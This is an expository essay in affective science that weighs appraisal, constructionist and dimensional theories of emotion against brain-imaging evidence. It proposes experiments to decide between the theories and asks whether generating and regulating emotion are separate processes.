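If the prime changed only the word people used, the result would fit the views of Scherer, Moors and Russell, because they all think people can name a state differently without changing the rest of it. Barrett would have to explain why the concept had no effect on what people did. If people primed with anger confronted the person more often, despite making the same appraisals as everyone else, that would count against Scherer's theory. It would count less against Moors's, because she could say that people who think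 of themselves as angry expect more from a confrontation. The experimenter should therefore ask about those expectations too.

The prime might also change the appraisals, as it may have done in 2008. The experimenter would then have to compare people who received different primes but made the same appraisals, and she would need many participants to find enough of them. She could also prime everyone with anger and vary only how much control they have over the noise. If both groups called themselves angry, but those with more control confronted the person and those with less control left, their appraisals would predict a difference in behavior that the word "anger" does not.

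## Whether brain imaging can decide between the theories

Questionnaires depend on the words people have for their emotions, but a brain scanner can record an emotional episode without the person having to name it. Most imaging studies of emotion use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag a few seconds behind nerve cell activity. fMRI locates activity to within a few millimeters but blurs together events less than a second apart.

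### What the theorists expect to see

Suppose researchers could scan the woman's brain a hundred times when she is afraid, sometimes in dark streets and sometimes elsewhere. A basic emotion theorist who places fear in one brain region would expect that region to become active every time, but not when she is angry or sad. A discrete appraisal theorist might agree, if he thinks an appraisal of danger triggers a fear circuit.

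Scherer expects no brain region specific to fear. In his theory, frights that the woman appraises alike should look alike in the brain, and the systems for evaluation, bodily response and action should become coupled during an episode. Russell would look for activity related to core affect, attribution and planning, with weaker links among them than Scherer expects and no activity specific to fear. Barrett expects networks that also serve memory and perception to produce all hundred frights, in combinations that vary with the situation. She also expects knowledge of past frights to affect the woman's brain activity before the woman hears anything.

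So Scherer, Russell and Barrett agree that fear has no region of its own, and the best-known imaging result is about exactly that.

### The 2012 meta-analysis

Lindquist, Wager and colleagues pooled imaging studies for *The brain basis of emotion* (2012). In these studies, people felt anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness, or perceived one of these emotions in someone else. *The Appraising Brain* (Brosch and Sander, 2013) gives the number of studies as 234. To count as the location of an emotion, a brain region had to be active during every instance of that emotion (consistency) and during no other emotion (specificity). Lindquist and colleagues tested four popular candidates: the amygdala for fear, the anterior insula for disgust, the orbitofrontal cortex for anger and the anterior cingulate cortex for sadness.

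Every brain region that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other. The amygdala tended to respond when people saw fear in others, but it showed no consistent response when they were afraid themselves, and it also responded when they felt disgust. In one analysis, the left anterior insula was more likely to be active when people felt anger than when they felt any other emotion, including disgust.

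This is strong evidence against one region per emotion, but not against dimensional appraisal theory. Lindquist and colleagues say they left appraisal models out because few appraisal researchers had studied the brain. They first describe some of these models as assuming dedicated mechanisms that trigger discrete emotions, citing Scherer among others.

Scherer (2012), in *Neuroscience findings are consistent with appraisal theories of emotion*, calls this a gross misrepresentation. He says the appraisals in his theory are criteria that the brain applies with its general machinery for perception, association and checking predictions. He adds that finding brain regions for categorization doesn't favor any theory about when people categorize or what follows from it. In their reply, Lindquist and colleagues sort their commentators in a table. They list Scherer and his colleague Sander with the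 basic emotion theorists on whether emotions are unique mental states, but Sander with the constructionists on whether each emotion has its own location in the brain.

The meta-analysis is also weaker evidence for construction theory than its fame suggests. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that they compared a hypothesis with very specific requirements to a more flexible one, so the specific one could fail much more easily. Barrett later wrote that a constructionist theory's validity depends on specifying what causes emotions, and the absence of a fear region doesn't specify those causes.

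Researchers still often present the choice as between locationist and constructionist theories. Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues (2022), in *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*, report a neural basis that different emotions share, but the rival they test is basic emotion theory. A brain-stimulation study from 2025, *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, likewise introduces locationist and constructionist theories as the predominant schools of thought. A reader could easily conclude that this evidence counts against appraisal theories, even though they were not part of the comparison.

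### Networks that serve the whole mind

The networks that emotions share are better evidence for construction. In *Functional grouping and cortical–subcortical interactions in emotion*, Kober, Barrett and colleagues (2008) analyzed 162 studies to see which regions tend to become active together. According to the review *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, they included studies that didn't distinguish one emotion from another and found six groups of regions.

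Lindquist and colleagues match these groups to the ingredients in their theory. Two groups belong to core affect, two to conceptualization (using past experience to make sense of sensations), and one to language and attention. The remaining group handles vision. The conceptualization network is also active when people remember their past, imagine their future or think about what someone else believes. This is what one would expect if emotions share ingredients with other mental states.

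But an appraisal theorist would expect much the same. To evaluate the footsteps, the woman has to remember earlier walks, imagine what might happen and guess what the person behind her wants. If appraisal uses general machinery, as Scherer and Moors think, it should engage these networks too.

Appraisal theorists and constructionists now interpret the amygdala, for example, in similar ways. Lindquist and colleagues think it signals that something in the surroundings matters, especially when the brain can't easily predict what it means. Brosch and Sander think it detects relevance to a person's concerns. Both descriptions explain why it responds to many things besides threats. Scherer objects that the constructionists' term "salience" covers only one aspect of relevance, but he says the construction-based position comes close to a rudimentary appraisal theory.

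### Brain regions for the appraisal criteria

Brosch and Sander went through the imaging literature one appraisal criterion at a time and proposed where the brain evaluates each:

| Criterion | Main regions | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Hippocampus, amygdala | The amygdala responds more to new things than to familiar ones |
| Relevance | Amygdala | Pictures of food evoke a larger response in hungry people than in people who have eaten |
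| Goal congruence | Anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | The cingulate responds when people make errors |
| Agency | Insula and motor regions for oneself; temporo-parietal junction, precuneus and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex for others | People judge who caused a movement |
| Norms and values | Anterior temporal lobe for norms; medial prefrontal cortex and dorsal striatum for values | People think about their own values |

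The evidence on relevance shows that the response depends on the person and not just on the picture. In another experiment, people read emotionally charged names such as "Hitler" and "Mother Teresa". Both positive and negative names activated the amygdala when people evaluated them, but only the positive names did when people judged how positive each name was. A fixed link between a stimulus and a response couldn't produce this difference.

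Brosch and Sander acknowledge that few of the studies took their hypotheses from appraisal theory, and that many had nothing to do with producing emotions. Much of the work on goal congruence, for instance, uses tasks in which people have to resist a habitual response. Brosch and Sander do cite evidence that activity in the cingulate predicts bodily arousal and negative feeling. Still, a region that responds to both typing errors and personal disasters is the kind of general mechanism that construction theorists have in mind. The list also leaves out control, which many appraisal theorists use to separate anger from fear.

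The findings on agency count against the simplest version of appraisal theory, in which each criterion has its own detector. When people judge that they caused a simple movement, the insula and motor regions are active. When they judge that they caused a more complex social event, the right temporo-parietal junction is active instead. Moors and Barrett can both accept this easily, Moors because she defines appraisal by what it produces, and Barrett because it is a case of degeneracy.

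### Event features against pleasure and activation

Brosch and Sander's proposal doesn't compare appraisal criteria with any alternative, but Skerry and Saxe made such a comparison in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (2015). They wrote 200 short stories, ten for each of 20 emotions. In one, an airline loses Caitlin's camping gear, keeps her waiting for two nights and refuses to compensate her. Twenty-two people read the stories in a scanner and rated how intense each character's experience was.

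Another 250 people rated the stories. Some rated 38 features taken from appraisal theory, such as whether someone had caused the situation on purpose. Others rated how pleasant and how activated the character felt, and how strongly she felt each of six basic emotions. A computer program given the 38 features identified the intended emotion for 57 percent of stories, compared with 65 percent for human readers and 5 percent for guessing. It did worse when given only the ratings of pleasantness and activation, or only those of the basic emotions, though the difference was less clear for the basic emotions.

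To find out which description best fits the brain's responses, Skerry and Saxe compared how similar each pair of emotions is under each description with how similar the brain's responses to them are. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and activated, so they are close together on Russell's two dimensions, but they differ widely in who caused the event and whether it has happened yet. If a brain region responds very differently to stories about anger and fear, these event features describe that region better than the two dimensions do.

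In the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, a region people use to think about other minds, the correlation between brain activity and ratings was .08 for the event features, .06 for pleasantness and activation, and .05 for the basic emotions. The differences were statistically reliable. The correlations are tiny partly because one person's scans are noisy, and when Skerry and Saxe pooled the participants, the correlation for the features rose to .28. The features also did better than the words in the stories or a simple list of the 20 emotions, and a reduced set of ten features did about as well as all 38.

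So the brain represents more about emotions than two dimensions can capture. But the participants were working out what Caitlin felt, and readers can understand that she is furious without feeling angry themselves. *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging* distinguishes in this way between an emotion in the stimulus and an emotion in the viewer. The result therefore concerns people's knowledge of emotions. Russell could attribute it to their scripts and Barrett to their concepts. Several of the regions belong to the network that Lindquist and colleagues assign to conceptualization.

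Skerry and Saxe point out another limit of any theory that uses a checklist of criteria. Eating a whole cake and then vowing to diet feels different from vowing to diet and then eating a whole cake, but the list of features may be the same for both.

A newer study supports Russell's dimensions. When an animal explores a room, certain brain cells fire at points that form a triangular grid, so their combined signal rises and falls six times as the direction of movement goes full circle. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) looked for this sixfold signal while people followed gradual changes in pleasantness and activation, shown as facial expressions or phrases. They found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and it carried over from faces to phrases.

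The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the only region in Skerry and Saxe's set where the 38 features did not give the best description. Ma and Kragel also chose the two dimensions along which the faces and phrases changed, so their result shows that the brain can use such a map but doesn't rule out others. In a report by Emory University (2026) on a related study, Kragel says that he wanted to know how the brain compresses emotional experiences. Compression leaves out information, and the map of pleasure and activation may leave out the appraisals.

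### Components and their synchronization

Neither studies of knowledge about emotions nor most studies of felt emotion can test Scherer's claim that components become coupled during an episode. In a commentary on the 2012 meta-analysis, Christian Waugh and James Schirillo explain that standard fMRI analyses assume a fixed time course for the brain's response and estimate only its height. In a study that let the timing vary, Waugh and colleagues found that the insula stayed active longer when unpleasant pictures provoked more intense feelings, a difference the standard analysis would have missed.

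Leitão and colleagues (2020) designed their study around Scherer's model. They scanned people who were playing a video game meant to provoke emotions, so the players had goals of their own and could do something about what happened. Each component of emotion engaged large networks that included the cortex and deeper structures. When the components were synchronized, the basal ganglia, sensory and motor regions, and midline areas of the brain were especially involved.

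Playing a game is closer to a real emotional episode than reading about Caitlin. However, the basal ganglia and motor regions also help people prepare movements, and playing a game involves many movements. To connect the finding with emotion, researchers would need to show that coupling is weaker at moments that require just as much action but matter less to the player.

Mohammadi, Van De Ville and Vuilleumier (2023) showed 20 people 40 emotional film clips and related their brain activity to ratings of 119 emotional moments on 32 features covering all the components of emotion. They found networks associated with novelty, goal relevance, pleasantness and the tendency to approach or avoid, among other things. In their account, different emotions arise from different combinations of activity in these networks.

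That account could pass for a constructionist one if "components" were replaced with "ingredients". Scherer and Barrett still disagree about what drives the combination. Scherer thinks appraisal does, while Barrett thinks emotion concepts do. A map of which networks are associated with which ratings doesn't show what drives the combination.

### What decoding can't show

Researchers increasingly train computer programs to predict what a person is feeling from brain scans, a method called decoding. Wager, Barrett and colleagues (2015) trained a program on the results of 148 studies. It correctly identified which of five emotions a study had investigated in 66 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. *Distributed affective space represents multiple emotion categories* reports distinguishable patterns, spread widely over the brain, for both basic and non-basic emotions. Angkasirisan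 cites work in which Horikawa and colleagues predicted dozens of emotions from fMRI.

Decoding an emotion or an appraisal from brain scans does not show that the brain has a mechanism for it. An electricity company can tell when a family is having dinner from the power used by the oven, lights and dishwasher, although nothing in the house detects dinner. Similarly, even if the woman's brain has no mechanism for evaluating control, a program might detect that she has little control from signs in her scans that she is getting ready to run, that her heart is racing, or that she is thinking of the word "fear".

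Failure to decode information proves little. Skerry and Saxe's program identified emotions from brain activity much less accurately than people did from reading the study's stories. They say the brain regions they examined may lack the information, or fMRI may be too coarse to detect it.

The labels also influence what a program finds. Angkasirisan describes research by Azari and colleagues in which programs trained with emotion labels often found different patterns from programs that sorted the data without labels. If so, a program trained to separate fear from anger may pick up any difference between them in that experiment, even if the brain doesn't organize its activity into those categories.

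Theorists also disagree about what a successful decoder would mean. Andrea Scarantino, a philosopher, argued in 2012 that a distributed network for each emotion would undermine the core of construction theory. Lindquist and colleagues had already said that widely distributed networks would be consistent with it. Wager and colleagues concluded that their patterns fit "componential and constructionist views", which does not favor either family of theories.

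### Variation within one emotion

Construction theorists now put more weight on how much the patterns for a single emotion vary. Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024) showed 21 people short videos of spiders, heights and social encounters and asked how afraid they felt. Many brain regions carried information about how strong the fear was, but in the vast majority of them the pattern depended on the situation. A program trained to recognize fear of spiders from activity in such a region would be poor at recognizing fear of heights. Doyle and colleagues (2021) found that patterns of network activity differed between people even when they felt the same emotion in the same context.

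These are serious problems for anyone who expects one pattern for fear, but Scherer doesn't. The three kinds of video differ on several appraisal criteria. A spider is an agent, unlike a cliff. It is easier to step back from a cliff than to walk out of a conversation, and only the conversation is likely to raise questions about norms. If each appraisal affects the brain separately, these fears should produce different patterns of brain activity.

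*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) shows that the same evidence readily fits both theories. It cites the 2012 meta-analysis and Satpute's research to show that variable brain patterns are the norm in human emotion, and it says they vary because *appraisal* assembles emotions anew each time.

But either side could explain any difference between two scans after the fact, by assuming different appraisals or different past experience. To test these explanations, researchers could record many frights from each person, along with how the person appraised each one, and check whether the frights with the most similar appraisals also produce the most similar brain activity. They could use Skerry and Saxe's method, replacing the stories with the participants' own episodes. The results would support Scherer if similarities in brain activity followed the appraisals,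 even across spiders and cliffs, and Barrett if they followed what people had learned to group together as fear, regardless of appraisal.

### An experiment that would commit the theorists

Such a study would still be correlational. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to vary appraisals and emotion concepts independently and scan the brain before any event occurs.

An experiment could use a game in which the participant holds some money that another player may steal. Each round begins with a cue asking her to recall a time she was either angry or afraid. She then waits ten seconds, long enough for fMRI to track her brain activity, without knowing whether a theft is coming. If the other player takes her money, the screen shows whether she has a good chance of getting it back, and she chooses whether to confront the thief or withdraw. The experimenter records her brain activity, heart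 rate and choice, and on some rounds asks her to rate her appraisals and name her feeling.

Because the cue and the chance of success vary separately, there are four kinds of theft: with an anger cue or a fear cue, and with high or low control. The theorists should then expect different results:

| Possible result | Scherer | Russell | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain pattern for low control is the same after both cues | Yes | Perhaps, but weakly | No |
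| Control changes brain, heart rate and choice together | Yes, closely | Only loosely | In a way that depends on the cue |
| With equal appraisals, the cue changes heart rate and choice | No | Hardly | Yes |
| With equal appraisals, brain activity during the wait predicts the reaction to the theft, and differs with the cue | No | No | Yes |

To include Moors's theory, the experimenter would also ask what the participant expects to gain by confronting the thief.

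Scherer, Barrett and Russell could each explain away an unfavourable result unless they agree beforehand on how to interpret the results. The cue, like the primes in the noise experiment, may change appraisals, so the experimenter has to compare rounds on which the participant gave the same ratings. Scherer would have to accept in advance that these ratings measure appraisals well enough. Barrett could say that a participant ignored the fear cue and used the concept of anger, so she would have to agree that people who name their feeling in line with the cue have used the cued concept. Russell would have to say how strongly the components can be linked before the result contradicts his theory, and he has no incentive to do so.

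The experimenter should also include rounds with no emotion cue, to learn what pattern of brain activity accompanies low control without one. If that pattern also appeared on the other rounds, it could serve as a check on the participants' ratings. It wouldn't prove that the brain has a detector for control, because other processes could produce a pattern that varies with control.

Heart rate and choice would provide much of the evidence in this experiment, and a researcher could measure both without a scanner. The scans matter most for the ten seconds before the theft, when the participant has no theft to appraise but, if Barrett is right, her brain is already preparing her for one.

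## Whether generating and regulating emotion are separate processes

The woman in the dark street may become frightened and then try to calm herself. Psychologists call the first emotion generation and the second emotion regulation. Regulation includes anything people do to influence which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they feel or show them. Gross and Barrett counted four publications that used the phrase "emotion regulation" in 1990 and 671 in 2005. But they write that the scientific existence of emotion regulation is "in considerable doubt", because theorists who disagree about what an emotion is tend to disagree about whether regulating one is a separate process.

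### Gross's process model

James Gross divides the generation of an emotion into four steps. A person is in a situation, pays attention to it, appraises it and responds. His process model of regulation adds five points at which she can intervene:

| Point | What she changes | What the woman in the street might do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Which situation she gets into | Take a taxi, because that street usually scares her |
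| Situation modification | The situation itself | Cross to the side with the lit shop windows |
| Attentional deployment | What she attends to | Count parked cars instead of listening |
| Cognitive change | How she appraises the situation, or her ability to deal with it | Tell herself it is probably a neighbor |
| Response modulation | Her response, once it has begun | Breathe slowly and keep her face calm |

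The order matters in this model because an emotion grows stronger over time. Gross therefore distinguishes regulation that comes early from regulation that comes once the emotion has developed. According to *Foundations and Extensions for the Extended Model*, a commentary on a later version of the model, Gross has since added an account of what makes people decide to regulate their emotions and what difficulties they have.

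### When the same thought counts as both

Cognitive change, the fourth row of the table, is hard to separate from generating an emotion. Appraisal is a step in generating an emotion, and changing an appraisal is a way of regulating one. Suppose the woman hears keys jingling and thinks, "That's probably my neighbor." If this is her first thought about the footsteps, it is an appraisal, and it generates relief or little emotion. If she thinks it two seconds into her fright, it is cognitive change, even though she has used the same evidence to reach the same conclusion.

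Defining regulation by timing, as any appraisal after the first, would include too much. If a woman is afraid of footsteps behind her and relaxes when they turn off into a side street, her appraisal has changed, but nobody would say that she regulated her fear. In Scherer's model, people revise their appraisals repeatedly during an episode, so nearly all of the episode would count as regulation.

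Her aim seems to be a better test of whether she is regulating her fear. She is if she looks for a harmless explanation *in order to* feel less afraid, but not if she only wants to know who is behind her. This test gives the right answer in the side street case. But different aims can involve the same process, just as someone can use the same strokes to swim for fitness or to reach a boat. It is an empirical question whether the woman's mind does anything different when she is trying to calm down.

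### What each family of theories implies

Basic emotion theorists treat generating and regulating emotion as separate processes. In the starkest version of this view, which Gross and Barrett describe, an object in the world triggers a circuit deep in the brain, and the cortex then either prevents the emotion or keeps it from showing.

Appraisal theorists do not sharply separate generating an emotion from regulating it, because they think overlapping brain circuits both cause and modify emotions. Those who see appraisals as causes can still use all five of Gross's points at which emotion can be regulated. For Clore and Ortony, however, many processes shape a feeling in parallel, and none of them regulates the others. These processes fit the woman's feeling to her situation and adjust it when the situation changes.

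Construction theorists think that the brain constructs mental states continually, and that any border between generating an emotion and regulating it is therefore arbitrary. They can still talk about regulation, but its meaning depends on whether they regard an emotion as more than its ingredients.

If emotions are emergent, as Wundt thought, a person can change either the ingredients of an emotion or the emotion itself. Sleep, exercise or a friend's hand on her arm can change how her body feels, and psychotherapy can change the knowledge she uses to make sense of that feeling. Because the emotion has properties that its ingredients lack, she might also act on it directly, in the ways Gross describes.

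An elemental theory such as Russell's includes no such product, so she can only change the ingredients. She might then construct a different emotion, or none at all if, for instance, she attributes her racing heart to too much coffee.

It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish these two versions. When the woman keeps her face calm, an emergentist can say that she is regulating her fear, while Russell can say that she is controlling some muscles. The emergentist's best case is someone who thinks, "I'm frightened, and that's silly," because she is responding to her fear *as* fear. But Russell can say that she has categorized her state as fear and is responding to what she takes it to be.

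Gross and Barrett suggest two ways construction theorists could distinguish generation from regulation without treating them as separate processes. They could use timing, so that making sense of a bodily feeling counts as generation at the start of an episode and as regulation later on. They could also use the sense of agency, because people speak of regulation when they feel that they are doing something, and of emotion when the meaning seems to arise on its own.

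These two suggestions sometimes classify the same case differently. A nervous flier who has practiced for years may calm down after takeoff without noticing that she does anything. This counts as regulation by timing but not by agency. If she deliberately tells herself before boarding that the flight will be fun, it counts as regulation by agency but not by timing, because the episode hasn't started. A construction theorist can accept this, since both are only ways of sorting experiences, but would have to specify which one they are using.

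Gross and Barrett were most surprised by how similar the appraisal and construction accounts of regulation were. In both, a person changes her emotion mainly by changing what something means to her. Appraisal theorists emphasize the meaning of her situation, while construction theorists emphasize the meaning of what is happening in her body. A therapist could treat a frightened client in much the same way under either theory.

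### The dispute over whether to keep the distinction

Gross defended the distinction between generating and regulating emotion in a 2011 article with Gal Sheppes and Heather Urry. They admit that it fits the everyday picture of emotions as passions that arise unbidden and then need controlling, and they discuss five ways it can be problematic. But they think it is useful in some circumstances, because researchers in many areas of psychology make the distinction and it has been useful in experiments. In a reply to the article, Mesquita and Frijda (2011) agree that it can be useful.

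Many researchers distinguish generating an emotion from regulating it, which shows that the distinction is convenient but not that it is correct. Experiments are better evidence. *Reconceptualizing Emotion Regulation* (Campos, Walle and colleagues, 2011) mentions research in which people watched an upsetting film. Those who thought about the film differently (reappraisal) reported less negative emotion and were less physically aroused, while those who tried to hide their feelings (suppression) showed them less. So Gross's model separates strategies that have different effects. But both strategies are kinds of regulation, and both could still be part of the same process that generates the emotion.

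Joseph Campos has argued for years against treating the generation and regulation of emotion as separate processes. In an earlier paper, Campos, Frankel and Camras hold that the processes behind the two are largely the same in the real world, and that the distinction is mostly useful for analysis. In the 2011 paper, Campos and colleagues add an account of what people do when they regulate. In one example, a young researcher whose article has just been accepted by a top journal wants to impress her colleagues, but she plays down her success because they want to protect their own standing and may put her in her place. On this account, she is managing a conflict between goals. She can give up a goal, modify it or persist with it, and her choice affects how proud she feels and acts. She need not have felt pure pride first and then restrained it.

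They also suspect that the laboratory created the sequence in Gross's model. Experimenters show a film that reliably upsets people and tell them when and how to regulate, so they find an emotion followed by its regulation. These conditions differ from everyday life. In one study they cite, 98 percent of the instances of regulation people reported took place with others present. But of 564 empirical articles on regulation in adolescents and adults published since 2001, only 66 studied people who were interacting with someone.

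Arvid Kappas, another critic of the distinction, compares emotion to the whole fire truck, not just the alarm bell, because emotion also helps deal with whatever set it off. When fear makes the woman run, and running gets her away from the man, her fear has removed its own cause, so it would be odd to say that a second process ended it.

These arguments are reasons to doubt that people first have an unregulated emotion and then regulate it. But generation and regulation could still be two separate processes that act together throughout an emotional episode, just as a car's accelerator and brake are separate pedals even though a driver uses both throughout a trip.

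Whether generating and regulating emotion are separate processes could depend on age. Thompson (2011), in *Emotion and Emotion Regulation*, describes regulation as gradually becoming part of emotion as people develop. At first, when a baby cries and a parent picks her up, the baby feels the distress and the parent does much of the regulating. An adult who has learned to expect comfort, or to do without it, may never feel distress the way the baby does.

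### Regulation as one construction after another

Barrett, Wilson-Mendenhall and Barsalou, in *A psychological construction account of emotion regulation and dysregulation*, explain in more detail how a single process would work. They call the set of predictions the brain makes from past experience at any moment a *situated conceptualization*, and describe regulation as the change from one situated conceptualization to the next.

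In Barrett and colleagues' example, someone walking in the woods meets a bee. If she draws on memories of being stung, her heart races, her hands sweat, and a stick on the ground looks like a weapon. If she then thinks of bees making honey, her heart is less likely to race. On the usual view, a reappraisal mechanism has acted on a fear mechanism. Barrett and colleagues argue instead that the brain has done the same thing twice, using different memories. The change feels like regulation because the person is aware of it and feels responsible for it. With practice it can become habitual, and then it no longer feels like regulation.

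Barrett and colleagues don't reject Gross's model. They borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. In their view, Gross describes the problem, and their own theory describes the steps and the parts. This makes the two accounts compatible, but the brain could solve the problem Gross describes with either one mechanism or two. Barrett and colleagues therefore still need evidence that generating and regulating emotion involve the same steps.

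Their theory also suggests a form of regulation that they say is missing from Gross's model. A person can learn to break an emotion down into simpler feelings, so that she experiences a tight chest and low energy instead of sadness. They compare this to a painter training herself to see patches of light instead of a bee on a flower, and they think some kinds of meditation work this way.

In support, they describe a brain imaging study in which people imagined themselves in situations of physical danger or social evaluation, then were cued either to feel an emotion or just to observe. Observing was associated with more activity in the visual cortex and less in the medial prefrontal cortex, which suggests that people were attending to sensations. But people who only observe a danger may also stop treating it as a danger to themselves. An appraisal theorist would call that a drop in goal relevance,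 and Gross could classify it as cognitive change.

### What the brain does during reappraisal

Ke Bo and colleagues (2024) looked for brain systems specific to regulating emotion and for systems used in both regulating and generating it. They used fMRI recordings from two earlier studies, one of 182 people and one of 176. Participants looked at unpleasant pictures, such as a bloody scene or a scary animal, and on some trials were asked to think about the picture in a way that made it less upsetting (Dartmouth, 2024). They also saw neutral pictures.

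This gives two comparisons. Looking at an unpleasant picture minus looking at a neutral one stands for generation. Reappraising an unpleasant picture minus just looking at one stands for regulation. To call a system specific to regulation, the researchers have to show that it does *not* respond in the first comparison, and an ordinary significance test can't show that. So Bo and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, including the hypothesis of no difference. They found four systems:

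| System | Unpleasant picture, compared with neutral | Reappraising, compared with looking |
|---|---|---|
| Front part of the prefrontal cortex | No difference | More active |
| Frontal and parietal regions and the insula | More active | More active |
| Mostly below the cortex, including the amygdala | More active | No difference |
| Toward the back of the cortex | More active | Less active |

The first row seems to support two processes, and the second seems to support one. Bo and colleagues interpret the shared system in the second row as having a general role in appraisal, which fits appraisal theory. But a constructionist would also expect shared systems, and could describe the same regions as giving meaning to the picture.

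The results count against the most extreme version of basic emotion theory, in which the cortex regulates an emotion by quieting a circuit deep in the brain, because the deep regions stayed as active as before. Appraisal theorists and constructionists can both explain this if the amygdala signals that something matters, since a bloody picture may still matter to someone who has found a less upsetting way to think about it.

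The system in the first row is a problem only for the view that generation and regulation use exactly the same regions, whereas Barrett expects the mix of ingredients to vary between states. The system may also have responded to the demands of the task, because people who reappraise have to remember an instruction, invent another interpretation and check whether it works, while people who just look do not.

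An experimenter could separate the effort of inventing an interpretation from the effect of having one. One group would see a bloody picture with the caption "film set", so that they appraise it as harmless from the start. A second group would see the caption five seconds later, and a third would have to come up with the idea themselves. If all three groups ended up equally calm, but the front of the prefrontal cortex became active only in the third, that activity would reflect the search for an interpretation. Calming down would not require a regulation mechanism beyond the appraisal itself.

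The study describes how two tasks differ and overlap in the brain. It doesn't favor either appraisal theory or construction theory.

### Later imaging studies

A much larger project makes even the description less certain. In *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026) analyzed 40 datasets with 2,175 people. They compared generation with reappraisal in the four largest datasets, which included 730 people, and looked at the network of regions that earlier research had linked to regulation. This network was more active during both, by 0.22 standard deviations for generation and 0.37 for reappraisal. The amygdala again responded to unpleasant pictures (0.16) but not to reappraisal (0.01).

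That seems to confirm the shared system, but it is only partly a new test, because two of the four datasets appear to be the ones Bo and colleagues had used. One dataset, from around the first COVID-19 outbreak, also differed a lot from the rest. Without it, the network responded *more* to generation (0.18) than to reappraisal (0.08), and the evidence that it responded to reappraisal at all was inconclusive. A network that psychologists have long regarded as controlling emotion may therefore respond at least as strongly when people simply look at something unpleasant as when they reappraise it.

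Sicorello and colleagues also asked whether people with more activity in this network are better at reappraisal, as one might expect if it were a dedicated mechanism for regulation. Across 1,958 people, the correlation with how much reappraisal improved their ratings was close to zero. This is weaker evidence against a separate mechanism than it sounds. People who respond strongly in one brain region tend to respond strongly nearly everywhere, which can hide the contribution of any one system. A mechanism can also matter in everyone without explaining why some people are better at using it. (Cars need brakes, but the cars with the largest brakes aren't always the ones that stop fastest.)

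Other researchers have moved away from studying single brain regions. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* (2026) relates successful regulation to shifts in activity across much of the brain. This resembles Barrett's idea of one whole-brain state following another. But an appraisal theorist who expects changes in attention, body and action tendencies would also expect widespread shifts in brain activity.

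*Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* (2026) compares reappraisal with acceptance, in which people let a feeling be instead of trying to change it by thinking differently. Both strategies engaged brain regions that people also use to think about themselves and others. The study suggests that these regions may support appraisal, but a constructionist could equally say that they supply concepts.

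The finding hardest to reconcile with a strict division between generating and regulating emotion comes from people who tried to make themselves feel worse. In *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Correlates of Cognitive Reappraisal of Negative Emotion* (2026), strengthening and weakening a negative emotion engaged a common network of frontal and parietal regions, mostly on the left. By Gross's definition, someone who deliberately reinterprets a picture to make it more upsetting is regulating her emotion, but she is also generating more of it. If she uses the same network in both directions, it probably supports deliberate reinterpretation rather than keeping emotion under control. However, the sample was modest, and each direction also engaged some regions that the other did not.

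## Whether the dispute is about facts, words or levels of explanation

Barrett, Wilson-Mendenhall and Barsalou reconciled their account of emotion regulation with Gross's by saying that his describes a problem and theirs describes how the brain solves it. If appraisal and construction theorists could divide the whole subject this way, much of their dispute would be unnecessary.

If Scherer describes which situations frighten the woman in the street and Barrett describes how her brain produces the fright, they are answering questions at different levels, and both can be right. If they agree about her pulse, her feelings and her wish to run, but only one of them calls her state fear, they disagree about a word. If they expect her pulse to do different things, they disagree about facts.

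The dispute contains all three kinds of disagreement, so anyone who applies one diagnosis to all of it will get part of it wrong.

### Marr's levels

Barrett and colleagues borrowed the distinction between levels from David Marr, who set it out in 1982. At the first level, a scientist states which output a process gives for each input. The second level covers the steps in between and how the process represents information, and the third covers the physical parts that carry it out.

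A pupil who multiplies 12 by 15 computes the product, 180. She might get there by adding 12 fifteen times, or by adding 120 and 60. She could carry out either method in her head or on paper.

"She got 180" and "she got 170" contradict each other, but "she got 180" is compatible with "she added 120 and 60" because they describe different levels, the answer and the steps that produced it. The levels still constrain each other, since anyone who correctly adds 120 and 60 gets 180.

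In *Theories of emotion causation*, Moors (2009) applies these levels to emotion. She thinks a theory should explain why some events cause an emotion and others don't, how strong the emotion is, and which emotion it is. One can ask each question at all three levels, though she says little about the brain.

Appraisal theorists have done most of the work at the first level. An insult, a computer crash or a bump against a kitchen cabinet can all make people angry, so these theorists looked for a relation to people's goals that such events share. In their theories, goal relevance explains whether an emotion occurs and how strong it is, and the other criteria mostly explain which emotion it is.

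According to Moors, few other theories seriously address this level. Barrett's theory, in the 2006 version Moors reviewed, instead describes mechanisms. Some produce core affect, which accounts for whether there is an emotion, how strong it is and whether it feels good or bad. Categorization accounts for whether the emotion is fear, anger or sadness.

### Whether one theory covers the "what" and the other the "how"

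This suggests that appraisal theory describes what the mind computes when it produces an emotion, while construction theory describes how the mind computes it.

The division works for some cases. Moors points out that categorization needs other information to draw on, because in Barrett's view the bodily side of core affect is not specific enough. Suppose a man loses something he values and feels bad. He has learned that people in his culture are sad about such losses, so he categorizes his feeling as sadness. To do this, he has to register that he has lost something he values, which an appraisal theorist would call an appraisal. The appraisal criteria then specify what information his brain uses, and Barrett's theory specifies how. The division also fits Moors's own definition of appraisal, which doesn't specify the operations involved.

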